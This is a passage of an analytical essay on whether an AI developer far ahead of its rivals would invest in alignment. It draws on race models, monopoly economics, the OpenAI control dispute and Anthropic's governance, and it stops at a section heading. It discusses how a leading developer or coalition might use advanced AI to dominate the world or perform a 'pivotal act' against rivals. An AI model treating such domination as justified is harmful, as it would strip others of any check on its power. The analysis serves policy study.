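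A leader may also believe that the world is safest under its own control. If advanced AI could kill everyone and the other developers are careless, a careful leader that gives up its lead lets careless people decide what happens. But this argument depends on the leader judging its own trustworthiness. Its rivals may be just as sincere in believing they are the careful ones, and at most one of them can be right that its sole control would be the safest.

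Finally, a leader could come to dominate without anyone deciding to. Executives might restrict a model because it is dangerous, keep research secret to protect it from spies, and make decisions in a small group because events are moving fast. Each choice could be sensible, but together they could leave outsiders with little power to object. If each of ten such decisions removed 10% of outsiders' remaining influence, they would have about 35% left. Amodei said in a podcast interview that he was uncomfortable with how power had become concentrated in a few AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

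Drift explains how a company could gain great influence better than how that influence could become permanent. To make it permanent, someone would probably have to do something that others recognise as a seizure of power, such as defying a court or ignoring an election. Until then, governments could still reverse the earlier decisions, unless they had come to depend on the company too much to act.

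### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested its first bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

Some prominent intellectuals wanted the United States to use its atomic advantage. Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times that it should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, and be willing to threaten war. He feared that otherwise there would be a later war in which both sides had the bomb. Newspapers reported a speech he gave in November 1948 as a call to attack before the Soviet Union could arm itself. Russell objected that he had recommended a threat, not an immediate attack. In the 1950s he denied having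 supported preventive war, but he admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had. He added that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

The mathematician John von Neumann was more direct, but the evidence is weaker. Life magazine called him an advocate of preventive war in an article published shortly after his death in 1957, and quoted him as asking why the United States should bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow rather than today. Life dated the remark to 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, so it does not show that he held this view during the monopoly, though he may have.

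The American government had practical reasons not to follow such advice. It had only two bombs at the end of 1945, nine a year later and 13 at the end of 1947. Even in May 1949, when it had many more, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The Soviet army might also have overrun much of western Europe, and the United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

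There were moral and political reasons too. NSC-68, a US government strategy paper from April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In 1946 the United States had offered to give up its bombs to an international authority, though only once a system of inspection and control was working. The Soviet Union refused because the Americans would have kept their monopoly in the meantime.

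Some of the four motives were clearly present. Russell's argument came from fear of a future rival. American politicians also believed the bomb was safest under American control. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. These motives led to secrecy and a larger stockpile, but not to an attempt at world domination.

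The United States probably could not have dominated the world, so this restraint is weak evidence of what a leader with sufficient means would do. Advanced AI might be able to govern a city, earn money and design a better bomb, none of which an atomic bomb could do. Using the bomb also meant killing huge numbers of people. A leader that could dominate through economic pressure, cyberattacks or dependent governments would not have to overcome the same moral revulsion. President Truman also had to answer to Congress and the voters, who do not have the same power over a company's chief executive.

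The comparison may exaggerate the danger from AI companies in one respect. The United States faced a hostile state with a huge army, so it had more reason to act out of fear than a company facing a commercial competitor does. That difference would shrink if a government took over the leading developer.

### The fight for control of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders argued about domination when they were still far from having the means for it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, but by the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that it would need billions of dollars, and they started planning a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. OpenAI (2024) published their emails while Musk was suing it.

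Musk's proposal for the board was less extreme than the "absolute control" that OpenAI's summary says he demanded. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would appoint four directors, and the other three founders would hold three seats. He expected the board to grow to about 16 members, which would leave him with a quarter of the votes. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so Musk's four directors could have kept the board at seven and held their majority indefinitely.

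Two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected to the plan in an email that Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017. They wrote that it gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities). Musk had told them he did not want this, but they were concerned that he would keep control as the company made progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he himself feared one under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They thought it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

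They also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and they asked how AGI related to his political goals. They admitted they had not pressed the issue of control because they expected their shares to make them money within two or three years. This is a good example of drift, since two people who feared an AI dictatorship had almost agreed to a structure they thought could produce one.

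Musk broke off the talks the same day and left OpenAI's board in February 2018. He later sued, accusing OpenAI and Altman of betraying the nonprofit's mission, and the case went to trial in the spring of 2026.

Altman's testimony made Musk look more ambitious than the emails do. According to DW (2026), Altman told the jury that Musk had first suggested taking 90% of the shares. He also testified that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When the other founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died, he reportedly answered that control should perhaps pass to his children.

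Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so he had an obvious interest in giving this account. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty with testimony from Sutskever and other former OpenAI leaders. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded that neither side had a reassuring story about governance. Brockman's private journal from November 2017, which OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes at length, includes the line "the true answer is that we want him out" and his view that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

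The jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the substance of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS. The 2017 emails remain better evidence of motives than the testimony because the people writing them were trying to persuade each other, not a jury, although OpenAI chose which of them to publish in 2024.

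### Do governance structures restrain leaders?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei placed AI companies like his own fourth among those who might use powerful AI to seize power, after China, democracies with advanced AI, and other autocracies. In passages quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that these companies control data centres and frontier models, know best how to use them, and could "brainwash their massive consumer user base". He wrote that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

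A warning like this shows that a leader has thought about the danger, which may make drift less likely, but it is weak evidence of how the leader would behave. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be using their warnings to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The companies' formal rules are better evidence, because they determine who can overrule whom.

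In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. It could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to make money for investors. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but couldn't make the decision last, because the company would have been worth little without its staff.

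OpenAI's structure has still had some effect. In May 2025 the company dropped a plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit still controls the business and owns a stake in it that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. Public officials with legal authority over the nonprofit supported the restraint this time, whereas the directors had faced employees and investors alone in 2023.

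Anthropic has a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can elect directors and have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trust serves a purpose instead of particular beneficiaries, and that the trustees receive advance notice of some major decisions. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

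Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of its board, but one of them left in May. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, that left the trust's appointees with three of six seats. Kingston also noted that the trust was down to three trustees, and that they seemed to have less expertise in alignment and loss of control than in foreign policy and economics. There is no public example of the trust overruling Anthropic's managers on an important decision.

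Anthropic then sold shares to the public, and its founders kept control. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its shares were trading by 20 November, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) reports that Amodei and six other founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

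Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the founders' majority covers general shareholder matters, while the trust elects most of the board. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left.

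A good argument for the special share is that it stops investors from forcing the company to put profit ahead of safety, and founders who worry about AI may be better stewards than investors who do not. However, it does nothing to protect the public from the founders. Its value depends entirely on what those seven people want, which is uncertain.

The legal scholars Fried and Reiter think the greater danger comes from the people meant to restrain a company. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), they compare OpenAI's old board with a similar one at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where they argue that independent guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. They think this explains why Anthropic adopted a "kill switch". In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026), they describe how a large enough majority of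 Anthropic's stockholders can abolish its trust and remove the directors the trust appointed. They expect this to discourage the trustees from "doing too much".

That may be good advice for protecting an investment. But the trust would be most useful when stopping the company was expensive, for example if executives were about to gain a monopoly by questionable means. Investors would then have the strongest reason to use the kill switch, and trustees who knew this might not act.

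The most effective restraint on a would-be leader so far has been informal. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman could refuse Musk's terms because he needed them to build the technology. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had similar power, though they used it to keep a leader in place. If AI took over the work of such people, a developer's formal rules would have to restrain its leader on their own.

### Whether benevolent domination would be wrong

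Some critics think it would be wrong for a leader to control the world even if it cured diseases and shared the wealth, because everyone else would have lost the ability to refuse. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Even a generous company that dominated the world would put everyone else in a similar position.

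This objection applies to domination, which gives others no choice, but not to every kind of success. A company that grows rich by selling useful products gains influence from customers who are free to say no, and people who win others over to their values leave them free to disagree. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) extends the objection, arguing that AI companies are already deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. An alliance of many countries would have a better claim to legitimacy than one company only if its citizens had a real say, which would be hard to arrange if AI advanced within months.

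There is also the practical objection that a leader's good behaviour before dominating everyone would be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. People behave well partly because they depend on others who can criticise them, refuse to help or punish them, and a dominant leader would be free of these pressures. Altman expressed a similar concern at the trial, saying that OpenAI's founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune (2026)).

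Others reply that a responsible leader may have to act, because if it refuses power, someone else may take it, or a careless developer may build an AI that nobody can control. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the first group with a sufficiently powerful and controllable AI would need to use it for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a lethal one. His example, which he did not seriously propose, was destroying the world's advanced computer chips. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the milder proposal that a coalition of democracies use a lead in AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that join them. That plan would leave power with elected governments, but people in other countries would have no vote in it.

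Yudkowsky's critics answer that planning such an act makes the emergency more likely. If rivals know that a developer is preparing to disable them, they have a reason to race, hide their work or attack first. The researcher Andrew Critch has raised this objection and would prefer that governments or other outside institutions do any enforcing.

The case for acting is strongest when the action is narrow and temporary. Many constitutions allow emergency powers but usually let someone other than the ruler decide when the emergency is over. A leader could follow that principle by stopping one dangerous project and then submitting to a court or an international inquiry. Lasting control of every other developer would violate it, even if that control began as a response to a real danger.

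A leader could promise to hand power back, but others would need a way to enforce the promise. According to Altman, Musk would not sign even an ordinary contract limiting his control of a small company. A court could have enforced that contract if he had signed it, but a leader that dominated the world could ignore the courts.

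## Why models of AI races predict more safety from a larger lead

Most formal models of AI races count against premise 4, the claim that a leader without close rivals has weaker reasons to invest in alignment. These game-theory models assume that each developer does what is best for itself, given what the others will do. In most of them, a leader can take more precautions without losing its lead when its nearest rival is further behind.

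*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of this kind. It began as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016.

### The basic model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

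A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − e if a rival's AI works safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the nearest follower by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can finish first only by going below s − Δ. Its AI would then work safely with a probability just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win instead, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only if

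s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the leader can choose

s = Δ/e

without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, and if Δ is at least as large as e, it can take every precaution. It has no reason to choose a lower level, because it wins anyway and would only make a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5. The follower would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3 to win, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3, the same as it gets from letting the leader win. The table gives the chance of disaster for other values.

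| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A larger lead never increases the danger here, and halving enmity does as much good as doubling the lead.

In the model, a lead (Δ) is the share of precautions the leader can take without falling behind, so converting it to months requires guessing how long precautions take. Suppose a team that took every precaution would finish two years later than if it took none. A seven-month lead, the average gap between American and Chinese models, is then a Δ of about 0.29. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would be 71%. A two-year lead would leave time for every precaution, which fits Amodei's view that an extra year or two could make a great difference. If full safety takes five years, as someone with Lifland's view might expect,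 a two-year lead is a Δ of only 0.4 and leaves a 60% chance of disaster. These figures also assume that each month of precautions reduces the risk equally, which nobody knows to be true.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random, with equal probability, from between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ and e are both 1 and the teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Extra teams raise the risk because they shrink the best team's average lead, from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five.

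*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Above a critical market size, companies race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

Less intuitively, more information about capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams, an enmity (e) of 1 and a µ of 2, there is no risk if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. According to the paper's abstract, the danger increases the more teams know, but the paper's equations allow exceptions. If e and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both teams know both,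 though it is still lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows either.

These averages cover both close and unequal races, so they don't show how information affects a leader that is far ahead. With two teams and both e and µ at 1, a team that knows nothing chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it learns that it is 0.2 ahead, it lowers that level to 0.2, but if it learns that it is 0.8 ahead, it raises it to 0.8. So a large lead makes a leader safer only if the leader knows about it. This is a serious limitation because developers do not see each other's unreleased models.

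Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability. In their own model, public information is usually safer than private information, except in races where even a small lead in performance is very likely to decide the winner.

The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume an extreme race of that kind. In their model, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory, so it is almost always worth making. Real races are less predictable. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance that its AI would be safe. If lowering the chance of safety to 72% raises the chance of winning to 52%, the team's chance of winning safely falls from 40% to about 37%,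 so even a team that hated its rival would not make the cut.

Uncertainty about who will win reduces the pressure to cut corners, and a larger lead reduces it further. A leader with a 90% chance of winning can gain at most ten percentage points by taking risks, while the same gain would double the chances of a follower who starts at 10%. An unequal race may therefore make the leader more careful and the follower less careful.

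### When followers gamble and when they give up

In the basic model the leader always wins, so the follower never causes the disaster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, built a model in which the follower can cause it. Two states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology, and in each period they decide whether to deploy it or wait. Deploying the most powerful version a state can build is riskier than deploying a version it understands better. Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster, with e always below 1.

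A simplified calculation with these payoffs shows when a follower would gamble. Suppose the follower is sure to lose if it waits, so its expected loss from waiting is e, the level of enmity. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing. Its expected loss is then 0.1 + 0.6e, which is less than e whenever enmity is above 0.25. If the follower is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 1%, with the same risk of disaster, its expected loss from deploying is 0.1 + 0.89e, and the gamble is worthwhile only if enmity is above about 0.91.

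A follower is therefore most dangerous when it hates losing and is still close enough for a gamble to work. Stafford and colleagues found that a race with such a follower can be more dangerous than a tie, because a follower that had caught up could compete with a version of the technology it understood better. When the competitors are less hostile or the follower's technology is too weak to win, the follower holds back and the gap is safer than a tie. A reckless follower can also make the leader less careful, since the leader may deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

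This example complicates the case for large leads but gives little support to premise 4. The leader takes risks because a rival still threatens it, and it would not have that reason if the rival were too far behind to win.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how a lead can divide the two sides. Each of two states either pauses, which makes its AI safe, or races, which leaves a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a disaster to be much worse than losing. Suppose a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and the loser gets nothing. For one of the settings they study, their formulas give these results:

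| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | What the states do | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both pause if they trust each other, and both race if they do not | 0% or 15% |
| 88% | The leader pauses and the follower races | About 6% |
| 99% | The leader pauses and the follower races | Under 1% |

In the middle row, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is enough to tempt it. So a moderate lead is safer than an all-out race but more dangerous than a joint pause, which the follower would no longer accept. A very large lead removes nearly all of the danger because the follower hardly ever wins.

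Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. A follower that expects the leader to discover the technology's dangers first has a reason to wait, because it can then avoid repeating the leader's mistakes.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose to move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward but increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

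The researchers found neither of the effects they had planned to test, those of the level of risk and of players' attitudes to risk. In a further analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 80% higher if the opponent had just made one. When both players had just moved safely, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. But that result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. For players who had just moved unsafely, the estimates imply that being ahead slightly raised the odds of doing so again. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that leaders are careful and followers reckless.

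### Leads in a race that continues

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends when one team wins, but companies earn money throughout a race and can go on competing for years. Models of such ongoing competition often assume that competitors are equally placed, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges, so they provide little direct evidence about leads. Some can still help by showing how much of the hurry comes from having a rival at all.

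In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. A company keeps going as long as the percentage gain in profit from further progress exceeds the risk of losing everything. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces this percentage gain and may increase it. The best technology in a two-company race therefore always gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it. A leader whose rival was hopelessly behind would be nearly a monopolist, so it might stop sooner than a leader with a close rival.

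*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference this could make. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Companies choose how much computing power to put into capability research, while safety research always gets 5%. A slower company therefore gives its safety researchers more time before its models become most dangerous.

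| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five competing companies | 15 months | 81% |
| Three competing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing companies | 28 months | 53% |
| One rule for all companies | 69 months | 6% |

Under Gan's formula, the only company in an industry would choose the same pace as the common rule, because it would have no rivals to beat and would bear the industry's whole loss. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and are not forecasts. The differences between the rows are more informative than the figures, though these differences also depend on Gan's assumptions.

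The companies in Gan's model start level, but its equation for the commercial prize can also be used to calculate a leader's incentives. When three companies are level, arriving a month sooner raises the expected value of a company's business by about 2.5%, leaving aside the extra risk and the benefit of earlier profits. A company four months ahead of two level rivals would gain almost as much, while a one-year lead would reduce the gain to 2.1% and a two-year lead to 1.3%. So even the lead in the opening example would only halve the commercial pressure to hurry, and leads as short as today's would barely reduce it.

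*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives premise 4 some support. In this model, by the same economists who wrote *Racing to Ruin*, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster is possible only when the best AI gets ahead of that research. The leading company can slow to the speed of safety research and let the follower catch up, after which both companies continue at that speed. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies might settle into this pattern or into an endless race.

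Whether slowing is worthwhile depends on the gap. This calculation uses the values from one of their examples and assumes, for simplicity, that the risk stays constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If the follower is 0.1 units of progress behind, slowing is worth 0.370 to the leader and racing 0.345. If the follower is 0.4 units behind, slowing is worth only 0.339, so the leader races forever. The main reward for slowing is a long period of safe growth for both companies, which begins only when the follower catches up. A leader that is further ahead waits longer and loses more of its lead in the meantime.

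In this case, a larger lead makes the leader less careful, even though it understands the risk and would lose all its profits in a disaster. The effect is small and depends on the follower racing to catch up regardless of what the leader does. If the risk is high enough, a leader that is level with safety research slows down no matter how far behind the follower is.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes a safe pace harder to maintain. If the safe speed is half the maximum and companies hide new models for four months, one can gain a two-month lead before its rival notices. Companies that can see each other's models can respond at once if one breaks the agreement, so better information about rivals reduces the danger, unlike in many cases of the basic model.

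### Sharing technology with followers

A leader that fears a reckless follower could offer to share some of its discoveries if the follower stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) examine this deal in *The IAEA Solution*. They named it after the International Atomic Energy Agency because it resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. By their count, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though they accept that military alliances also helped limit the spread.

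Regular payments would not work as well as shared knowledge. Once the leader was far enough ahead, the follower could no longer threaten to rejoin the race, and the leader could stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the follower able to compete, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise.

The size of the lead affects whether the leader and follower can reach an agreement. When ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade the follower to leave the race if the follower is far enough behind. When those benefits and the prize for winning are both large, the leader wants a deal only if the follower is close enough, so a very large lead could prevent an agreement.

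In Gan's model, development would also be safer if companies shared everything, even though this would remove the lead. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. The danger in the model therefore comes largely from the chance to overtake a rival, which disappears both when one company has no rivals and when companies cannot keep secrets from each other. Gan adds that real publication is slower and less complete, and that it would also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

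### What premise 4 has to deny

The conclusion that a large lead produces full safety depends on five assumptions in the basic model.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| A disaster costs the leader everything it could have gained, and it counts all the harm | A leader without rivals takes fewer precautions than it should |
| The leader knows how likely a disaster is | An overconfident leader takes too few precautions |
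| The leader knows the size of its lead | It cuts corners to beat a rival that is far behind |
| The leader wants nothing more after winning | It keeps hurrying to earn more or stay ahead |
| Precautions only slow a team down | Close competition can reward precautions |

Premise 4 is true only if a leader with no close rival would not take every precaution. Defending it therefore requires rejecting the assumption that the leader suffers all the harm from a disaster, that it knows the risk, or that it wants nothing more after winning. Rejecting the assumption that the leader knows how far ahead it is would not support the premise. A leader that wrongly believed a rival was close would act as it does in a close race, so its lead would make it neither more nor less careful.

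A larger lead can increase safety even if the leader would be careless without rivals. Suppose a leader ignores some of the harm its AI might do to others, and so would choose a safety level of 0.7 if it had no rivals. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, competition lowers its safety level to 0.2. As its lead grows, its safety level rises to 0.7 and stays there, so it never becomes fully safe.

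A lead can reduce alignment investment only by removing a reason for caution or adding a reason to hurry. It could remove a reason for caution if competition had been rewarding precautions. If customers preferred safer AI, for example, a close rival might push the same leader to raise its safety level to 0.9, and the level would fall back to 0.7 once customers had no good alternative. Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes this possibility because every precaution lowers a team's score. A lead could add a reason to hurry if the leader valued staying ahead, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, or if it saw a chance to dominate its rivals permanently.

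## Why a leader without close rivals might still neglect alignment

A large lead gives a developer time for alignment work, which is why it is better than a small one in most race models. But the developer's managers may prefer to use that time for something else. Economics and psychology suggest at least six reasons they might. No AI company is known to have been two years ahead, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

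### Losing the comparison with competitors

Amodei's "race to the top" is a theory of how competition can improve safety. A careful company's practices attract recruits, and its competitors then copy those practices. The company also publishes its safety methods, which others can use, and detailed analyses of AI's risks, which help the public oversee the industry. Amodei adds that customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure. He does not mean that careful developers should hurry to build powerful AI before careless ones do, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

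A leader without close rivals has less reason to fear losing staff and customers over safety. An engineer who objects to a company's safety record can join a competitor, and a customer can buy from one. But if the nearest competitor is two years behind, the engineer has to give up the most advanced work and the customer has to accept a much worse product, so both are more likely to stay with the leader. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a similar pattern in economic research on product safety. Companies that sell close substitutes try to win each other's customers with safer products, and sometimes spend more on safety than it is worth. Companies whose products have no close substitute act more like monopolists and cut safety to raise profits.

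Amodei concedes a tension in his theory, because a lead gives a careful company more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off because he finds even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can pursue a race to the top from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent. A careful follower could therefore put pressure on a careless leader, but only while it was close enough to attract the leader's staff and customers.

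It is less clear how much of this pressure developers face even when they have close rivals. Staff and customers can reward only the safety work they can see. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, even though several developers were competing closely at the time.

Competitors also share a reputation, which tempts each of them to rely on the others' caution. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that one operator's mistake could turn the public against all of them. A leader with most of the AI market would suffer most of the reputational damage from an accident itself, so it would have more reason to prevent one. But it would have no equals to check its conduct, whereas the nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout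 describes how the institute once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

### Why a monopolist might choose the wrong quality

Economists think a monopolist can make good products, but *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) showed that it chooses quality to suit the customers who are closest to leaving, because they limit the price it can charge. Prices do not reflect how much quality is worth to everyone else.

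Suppose an AI company without rivals charges 100 customers the same price. Ninety are small firms that would leave if they got any less for their money, and ten are hospitals that would stay at a much higher price. Extra safety testing would cost $1,500. It would be worth $10 to each small firm and $100 to each hospital, or $1,900 in total. But the company can raise its price by only $10 without losing the small firms. That would bring in $1,000, less than the testing would cost, so the company does not do it.

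A monopolist can also set quality too high. If the ten customers closest to leaving would each pay $20 for the testing and the other 90 have no use for it, the company can charge everyone $20 more. It then collects $2,000 for testing that costs $1,500 and is worth only $200 to its customers. *Quality and Imperfect Competition* shows that a monopolist chooses the wrong quality whenever the customers closest to leaving value it differently from the rest. In AI, quality seems more likely to be too low, because the customers who most need reliability, such as hospitals and armies, may also find it hardest to do without the best model.

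A monopolist that sells several versions of a product also has a reason to make the cheap one worse. If it is too good, customers who would have paid for the expensive one will buy it instead. Mussa and Rosen found that a monopolist therefore almost always offers lower quality than competing companies would. This is less worrying for alignment than for other kinds of quality, because developers train much of an AI's good behaviour into the model itself. They save little by leaving it out of the cheap version, and they can more easily make that version slower or limit its use.

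A secure monopolist may also do less research. *Product Innovation Incentives* summarises Kenneth Arrow's 1962 result that a monopolist gains less than a competitive company would from a cheaper way of making an existing product. Suppose one customer would pay $99 for a unit of some AI service, the next $98 and so on, and each unit costs $60 to supply. A monopolist earns the most by selling 20 units at $80, for a profit of $400. If an invention cuts the cost to $50, its best profit is $625, a gain of $225. In a competitive market, the price is $60 and nobody makes a profit. If only one company there had the invention, it could sell 40 units at just under $60 and gain almost $400. The monopolist gains less because it was already making a profit before the invention.

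A method that made AI cheaper to supervise would fit this example. But *Product Innovation Incentives* also shows that the result can reverse for new products. In its model, a monopolist has a stronger incentive to introduce a higher-quality product than a company that would have to compete with the old version. Better alignment might well lead to such products, for instance an AI agent that customers trusted to work unattended for months. Arrow's effect would also apply to capability research, so a secure monopolist might improve its AI more slowly and leave more time for alignment.

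A monopolist might also do more alignment research because it would keep more of the benefits. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that markets underfund research because discoveries spread through use and hiring, so inventors cannot keep all the benefits. Suppose a safety method costs $300 million to develop and saves a company $1 in accident costs for each user. A leader with 400 million users would gain $100 million by developing it. If four companies have 100 million users each, none can recover the cost alone, and each would prefer that another paid for it.

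### Competition and safety in other industries

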